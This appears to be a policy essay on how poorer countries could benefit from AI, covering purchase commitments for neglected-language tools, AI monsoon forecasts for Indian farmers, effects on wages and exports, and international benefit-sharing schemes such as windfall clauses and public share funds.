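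A ministry that buys AI for thousands of clinics can influence developers more than a test can, because the company that wins the contract gets paid. The contract can require good results on local questions, alongside the terms on switching supplier. Such a contract suits adaptation work that takes months. For research that takes five years, the ministry would need to make a binding commitment to buy, because a company is unlikely to start if it can only hope that the next minister will still want the product.

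One candidate for such a commitment is AI that can hold a conversation in a neglected language over an ordinary phone call. The Center for Global Development expects companies to underinvest in it because internet products are easier to make money from. The vaccine rule would need changes, because it rewarded companies for building factories, and a software company can rent more computers when demand grows. Fixing the price for ten years would also be risky for the buyer. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a price that just covers the cost of running the model today would be 169 times the running cost in two years. A general model might also learn the language without the donor's money, and the donor would then have paid for something that was coming anyway.

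### How a seller could game the rule

Quality is harder to specify for AI than for vaccines. Suppose a donor promises to pay for speech software that gets no more than 10 per cent of Hausa words wrong on average. A company tunes its product for city speakers, who make up 90 per cent of the test recordings, and gets 6 per cent of their words wrong. For rural speakers the figure is 45 per cent. The average is

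0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 45 = 9.9 per cent,

so the company qualifies with a product that rural callers can barely use. The donor could require every group of speakers to pass separately, but then it must decide which groups count and who tests them. Payment per conversation would create a different problem, because a confusing chatbot would earn money from every repeat call.

Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may also lobby for specifications that fit their own product and exclude rivals, and that those close to having a product have the most reason to do so. Asking recipient countries to pay part of the price is a useful check, since a ministry will not want to spend its own money on something that passes the test but doesn't help. However, this requirement may keep the poorest countries out.

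Vaccine buyers already had institutions to rely on when the advance commitment began. PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010*, which draws lessons for digital tools, traces the World Health Organization's system for approving vaccines to the 1980s and global pooled purchasing to the late 1990s. AI has no equivalent body to certify that a Hausa-language health adviser works, so a donor might do better to fund tests and ordinary purchasing before offering an advance commitment.

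### Why companies neglect farmers' forecasts

AI weather forecasting is an example of these levers in use. Most Indian farmers without irrigation must choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Sowing at the first shower can be ruinous if a long dry spell follows. A forecast costs nearly the same to produce for one farmer as for millions, but a company that sells it to one farmer can't stop the neighbours from hearing it. The company also gets only one chance a year to show customers that its forecast was right.

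Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) found in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* that farmers in Telangana offered little for a forecast, even with a sales method designed to encourage honest offers. They offered similarly little for insurance that would pay up to $190 if the rains came late. The researchers suspect that some farmers expected to hear the forecast for free, though neighbours' beliefs did not measurably change. Lack of cash or doubts about a new product could also explain the low offers.

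Public forecasts also left a gap. India's weather service predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor predictor of when rain will reach farms elsewhere.

### What farmers in Telangana did

The forecast in the Telangana experiment came from an older statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute in Germany, although the World Bank presents the results as a success for AI. The results show what farmers do with a good forecast, regardless of how it is produced.

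The study covered 250 villages in 2022. Researchers randomly chose 100 to receive the forecast, 100 to receive nothing and 50 to receive the insurance offer. They asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when the monsoon might come. Farmers in the forecast villages then learned, about a month ahead, that it would arrive at roughly the usual time. This was good news for farmers who had expected it later and bad news for those who had expected it earlier. The forecast was correct, and it moved farmers' expectations 26 per cent closer to the true date.

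| What farmers had expected | Change in land cultivated | Change in spending on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 22% less | 9% less (could be chance) |
| Average monsoon | 3% less (could be chance) | 4% less (could be chance) |
| Late monsoon | 21% more | 31% more |

The forecast hardly changed the average amount of land farmers cultivated, because the optimists' cuts offset the pessimists' expansion. Measuring only averages would have missed this response. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop such as cotton.

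Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent across the forecast villages. Farm profits did not clearly rise for any group, and they fell among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, as one would expect given that they farmed less land. Floods in July had also damaged many crops. Production rose by 57 per cent among farmers who had expected a late monsoon and escaped the floods, but that comparison uses fewer than half the farmers and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

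### Building an AI forecast for 38 million farmers

In 2024, a pilot sent 8.6 million farmers text messages with the weather service's forecasts of total seasonal rainfall, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. Burlig and colleagues cite earlier research that found such forecasts unrelated to actual rainfall in much of India. Sending forecasts to millions of farmers was evidently easier than producing reliable ones.

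For the 2025 monsoon, researchers working with India's agriculture ministry first compared seven forecasting models over nearly 60 monsoon seasons, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that AI weather models are usually trained to minimise errors over the whole globe and over periods shorter than a day, so nobody had trained them to predict the start of the monsoon. Based on the comparison, the researchers selected Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. Both were openly available, and such models can run on a desktop computer.

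Neither was good enough alone. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a forecast should beat what farmers can already work out for themselves. A farmer who has seen no lasting rain by 26 June knows that this year is late. The chance that the rains will start in the coming week is then

historical chance of a start in that week ÷ historical chance of a start after 26 June.

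In one region the first number is 9 per cent. The rains start after that date in about 21 per cent of years, and dividing the first number by this share gives 42 per cent. A model could easily beat the 9 per cent and still give farmers less information than they already had. In forecasts more than one week ahead, the AI models did not reliably beat the tougher standard.

Aitken and colleagues therefore blended the two models with more than a century of Indian rain-gauge records. The blend gives more weight to a predicted wet spell when the records suggest it will last, and can rely more on the records for later weeks. In tests on 2000–2024, its predictions for the coming week were about 15 per cent more accurate than the farmer's reasoning, by a standard measure of error, and they remained more accurate by a smaller margin up to four weeks ahead. The blend gives probabilities instead of telling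 people when to sow, because a farmer with irrigation or a second income can take a risk that would ruin a neighbour.

The ministry texted the forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. PxD, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, tested the wording. AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid part of the cost. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks, and the blend predicted the pause.

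The timing was less successful. The forecasts covered 28 map squares, each roughly 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the rains had started before the first message went out. The forecasts were also too coarse to reflect local differences, as villages at opposite ends of a square can get their first lasting rain on quite different dates.

In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, according to the ministry's account in Asia Insurance Post. The surveys had no comparison group, and some of those farmers might have changed their plans anyway. Michael Kremer, who co-directs the University of Chicago's forecasting initiative, estimates that such forecasts earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. The estimate is plausible because each text costs very little, but nobody had measured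 that return in 2025. Text messages may also persuade fewer people than the forecast the Telangana farmers heard in person, through an organisation they trusted.

PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in Odisha in which farmers in 57 randomly chosen areas received forecasts by voice call and text, while those in 61 others received only texts. The comparison can show what calls add, which matters for farmers who cannot read, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it.

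India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That year's rains were late and erratic, and *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) still listed weak local advice among the threats to small farmers. Other countries could copy the method even with shorter rainfall records, since the blend lost little accuracy when Aitken and colleagues gave it fewer years of data. These countries would first have to test the models on their own rainy seasons, then pay people every year to run the forecasts and send the messages.

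## How could poorer countries share in the gains from AI?

An Indian farmer with a good monsoon forecast can grow more cotton, but she owns no part of the companies that built the forecasting models, and her income still depends on the price of cotton. A country could have useful AI throughout its clinics and farms and still become poorer if AI used elsewhere reduced the value of its exports. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that this could happen to many developing countries.

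### How a richer world can leave a country poorer

Many poor countries export goods that depend mainly on cheap labour, such as clothing, and use the money to import food and machinery. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, world output is

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is the world's capital (including professional skills), L is its ordinary labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. Firms adopt it because it increases output, but workers then get a smaller share of that output.

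Suppose the world has four units of capital for each unit of labour, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises from 100 to about 115. Workers' income nevertheless falls from 60 to about 57, while the income of capital's owners rises from 40 to about 57. A country with nothing but labour to sell loses about 4 per cent of its income. If the world had ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the same change would raise wages by about 5 per cent, because labour would be scarce enough for the extra output to outweigh the smaller share. For a small change in α, wages fall when

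ln(K ÷ L) < 1 ÷ (1 − α).

In the first case, the owners of capital gain nearly seven times what workers lose, so they could easily compensate the workers. A government can arrange this with taxes if both groups live in its country, but not if the owners live in California and the workers in Bangladesh.

The fall in wages may not last. Higher profits encourage investment, and in the simplest version of the model the additional capital eventually raises wages above their old level. But if land or minerals are also scarce, the owners of those resources may take the gains instead of workers. Countries that export oil or metals face a separate risk, because AI that helps factories use less of these materials lowers their price.

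Profits also tend to go to the countries where AI companies are based. Software is expensive to create and almost free to copy, so one company can serve the whole world, and the data it collects from users helps it stay ahead of competitors. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that this will produce "superstar countries" that collect most of the profit.

Other governments find that profit hard to tax. A multinational can charge its local subsidiary so much for a licence that the subsidiary has little profit left to declare. One remedy is to divide the company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula, but each country's share depends heavily on the formula chosen. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion, and a poor country has 1 per cent of its users but only 0.1 per cent of its sales, because most people there use the free version. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the country would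 receive $20 million under a formula based on users and $2 million under one based on sales. Governments can tax digital sales instead, but Canada cancelled such a tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A smaller economy would find such pressure harder to resist.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

In August, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It also estimated that AI could make another 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer group more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in the richer one.

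These percentages describe the tasks in people's jobs and are not forecasts of lay-offs. They also leave out much of what worries Korinek and Stiglitz. A sewing-machine operator counts as safe because a chatbot cannot sew, but her factory could still lose orders to one in Ohio that uses robots.

Low exposure also means that AI can improve fewer tasks. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both groups gain, but developing economies catch up much more slowly. If those rates persisted, developing economies would take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, instead of about 25.

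One would expect losses to appear first in outsourced office work, but the evidence there is mixed. One major freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace, though clients may have moved some of that work to other platforms. The World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, and others that found no measurable effect.

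Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In data from 84 economies, the release of ChatGPT clearly reduced advertisements for the most replaceable jobs in high-income countries, but the effect elsewhere was too small to distinguish from chance. In South Asia, however, monthly listings fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations that were most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. Hiring slowed more at the local branches of multinationals than at local firms, perhaps because multinationals can move work between countries more easily. Advertisements do not show how many people lost jobs they already had.

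Even a small loss could do lasting damage if it falls on the sector that was expected to grow. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, and the World Bank considers these countries vulnerable because so many of their educated young people are already unemployed.

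Some developing countries earn money by supplying the AI industry. Developing countries account for at least a third of world exports of the goods AI needs, but the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico and Malaysia, none of which is a low-income country. Supplying the industry also does not guarantee a large share of the profit. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled data for leading AI models earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

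### Access, resources or money?

AI benefit-sharing means giving other countries access to AI, the resources to build it, or part of the income it earns. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines all three.

| | Access to models | Resources to build | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Cheaper subscriptions | Shared computers, data, training | A share of profits or taxes |
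| Who would pay | AI companies or their governments | Governments, donors or companies | Shareholders or rich countries' taxpayers |
| Who would decide how to use it | Users, within the provider's rules | Whoever allocates the computers and grants | Households or governments that receive it |
| What could bind the giver | A supply contract | A contract or treaty | A contract, a tax law or shares already handed over |

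Access is the easiest to provide, and companies have commercial reasons to do so. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. That August OpenAI launched a plan in India for 399 rupees, less than $5, so a donor who had subsidised Indian subscriptions would have achieved little.

Access to AI alone also does little to stop export prices from falling, and could even lower them further. If AI helps only one country grow more coffee, its farmers gain, but if it helps every coffee-growing country, the price may fall and coffee drinkers in rich countries may get much of the benefit.

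Sharing the resources needed to build AI could create local companies whose profits a country can tax. But each resource is useful only with the others. A university with enough computers for ten projects, engineers for three and data for two can complete only two projects, and more computers would not change that. Training more engineers may not help either if they leave. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India remained there in 2022. A national model could give such people a reason to stay, but it would be an expensive way to keep them.

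Money is the most flexible of the three, and the only one that can help a family with no phone. It is also the hardest to obtain, because companies and taxpayers get the least in return. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations' long-standing target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

### Sharing a windfall

In 2019, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as a set percentage of world output. The company would sign before anyone knew whether its profits would get that high.

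Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, and the company promises a fifth of any profit above it. A company with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing, while one with $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, or about $230 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The clause is therefore a kind of insurance against an extraordinary concentration of wealth. It would provide nothing for a Filipino call-centre worker who loses her job while AI companies' profits are still below the threshold.

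The promise costs the company little to make because it will probably never have to pay. If the payment comes due, the company will have a strong incentive to avoid it, by moving profits into a subsidiary or persuading others that circumstances have changed. Its shareholders may also argue that the directors have no right to give the money away.

OpenAI has changed such a promise. It originally capped its investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The non-profit now benefits from ordinary growth as well as from a windfall, but it gave up its claim to everything above the cap. OpenAI did not promise anything to poorer countries in particular under either arrangement.

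Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for a group of governments to create a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers, then distribute the dividends internationally. Once it owned shares, the fund would be in a stronger position than one that relied on donations. It would grow when AI companies prospered, which may be when other people most needed compensation. Somebody would still have to pay for the shares, and poor countries could lose money if share prices fell.

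Members would also have to agree on how to divide the income. If a fund split $1 billion equally between the UN's 193 member states, Tuvalu would receive about $500 for each of its roughly 10,000 people, while India would receive about a third of a cent per person. Dividing the money by population instead would leave Tuvalu with very little. Poorer countries have had little say in comparable decisions. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN sample of seven recent AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN system, in which the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that the largest companies set standards in practice, because other countries have to build on their products.

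### The code of conduct that nobody adopted

Governments have tried before to write rules for sharing technology. In 1974, the UN General Assembly called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer, and negotiators held six sessions on it between 1978 and 1985. Developing countries wanted a binding code to ban contract terms that hindered their development, such as a clause that obliged a buyer to hand its improvements back to the seller. Western governments wanted voluntary guidelines, and objected to such terms only where they restricted competition. The two sides also disagreed about whose laws should govern disputes, and they never adopted the code.

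The binding rules that governments agreed on in 1994 mainly protected the owners of technology. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents and copyrights, and a country that wins a dispute can impose trade sanctions. Rich members must also encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but the agreement does not specify how much. Suerie Moon studied the reports that rich members filed on this duty and found that many of the listed programmes either did not target those countries or did not transfer technology.

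Developing countries had enough votes in 1974 to start the negotiations but could offer rich countries little in return for a binding code. They may have more to offer on AI. The United States needs other governments to help enforce its limits on chip exports, and any agreement on AI safety would be weak if many countries stayed outside it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that access to AI could be an incentive for countries to join. Each side could then withhold something if the other broke the agreement, which the code's supporters could not do. The poorest countries might still do badly, since a country with no chip industry and few data centres has little to withhold.

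### Would people do better with cash?

A gift of AI may be worth less to its recipient than it cost. The American aid agency USAID funded experiments in Rwanda that compared its own programmes with cash. In one, the economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin tested a child-nutrition programme against cash grants of equal cost in 248 villages. After about a year, neither had improved children's growth or diets. The programme had increased families' savings, while the cash had helped them pay off debts and buy productive assets. Only a much larger grant, of more than $500 per household, improved diets, with some signs of better growth.

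In their second experiment, with underemployed young people, job training raised working hours and savings. Cash of equal cost did the same and also raised income and consumption. Training did better only at improving business knowledge. But in a Ugandan trial, Richard Sedlmayr and colleagues found that grants combined with training and mentoring worked better than a version that converted the whole programme into cash.

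A donor who plans to spend $300 per person on AI training could run the same test by giving a random half of the applicants $300 instead. The comparison is less useful for very cheap services. If a year of crop advice costs $3.30 per farmer, the alternative is a $3.30 grant, which is unlikely to make much difference, so the advice only has to be slightly useful to do better. Cash for individuals also cannot replace shared resources such as recordings of spoken Hausa.

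### What could sharing make worse?

Wider access to AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The danger depends heavily on what is shared. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can look for misuse and close an account, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Giving cash or a tool that only screens for tuberculosis adds little risk. Dennis and colleagues point out that poorer countries could suffer most from a disaster because they have fewer resources to respond.

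A company that lends computing power could check that nobody is using it to train a dangerous model, but it would then also learn what a borrowing ministry was working on, and could cut the ministry off. Such checks would undermine the independence the loan was supposed to provide.

Large transfers may enrich officials instead of citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz think that spending on schools and clinics may be less prone to corruption than direct payments, partly because only people who need a clinic have much use for one. Sending money straight to people's phones bypasses dishonest ministries but does not eliminate theft. In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly disclosed that thieves, including some of its own staff, had taken about $900,000 meant for families in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Sending money directly also means that foreigners decide who in the country gets help, which becomes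 harder to defend as the sums grow.

Donors can benefit from giving goods instead of money, as they did when they supplied ploughs from their own factories. The US Export-Import Bank lends money to foreign customers to buy American AI. The loans may help both sides, but customers cannot use them to buy a better Chinese or Indian product. The OECD has long estimated that tying aid to the donor's suppliers raises costs by 15 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, a $100 million gift would buy what the recipient could have bought elsewhere for $80 million.

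A government that relies on donated AI may feel unable to refuse when the donor's government asks for a vote or a trade concession, and this could hurt it more than paying a high price would. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a major influence on how the benefits of AI spread. That rivalry could also help poorer countries, because a government with two offers can bargain, provided its systems can run on either.

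### Promises made in 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that included a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely. Several leading developers said they would test their models in more languages and publish aggregated statistics on how people use those models. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the "Global South" by the end of the decade. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for $3 billion for a global fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

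These differ greatly in what they would transfer to poorer countries. The developers' promises cost little and are easy to check, since outsiders can see whether the developers publish the statistics and test results. Microsoft's $50 billion is an investment that the company hopes to earn back from customers. It may bring better services, construction work and some tax revenue, but Microsoft will keep the profits. Guterres's $3 billion was a fundraising target that nobody had yet agreed to fund. The World Bank puts infrastructure spending by the biggest American AI companies at more than $750 billion for 2026, which is about $3 billion every day and a half.

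The UN has set up the new institutions it promised more readily than it has provided money. Its scientific panel of 40 AI experts began a three-year term in February (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). By July the UN was warning that AI's rapid spread could worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, 2026, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*). That month China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatory countries. Membership may give these countries a voice, but it does not provide computing power. In late September, developing countries were still asking for a greater role in writing the rules (Dunya News, 2026, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*).

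Governments can withdraw funding they have already committed. In 2023 the United States joined Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation in a programme worth about $100 million for AI in Africa, but the US government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, less than two years later.

A ministry that receives such an offer could ask how much will be paid, when, and who is legally responsible for paying. It should also ask how much of the money is new. If a company offers $100 million in computing credits, but $60 million of that repeats an earlier announcement and developers use only half of the rest before the credits expire, the country receives $20 million in new help, valued at the company's own prices.
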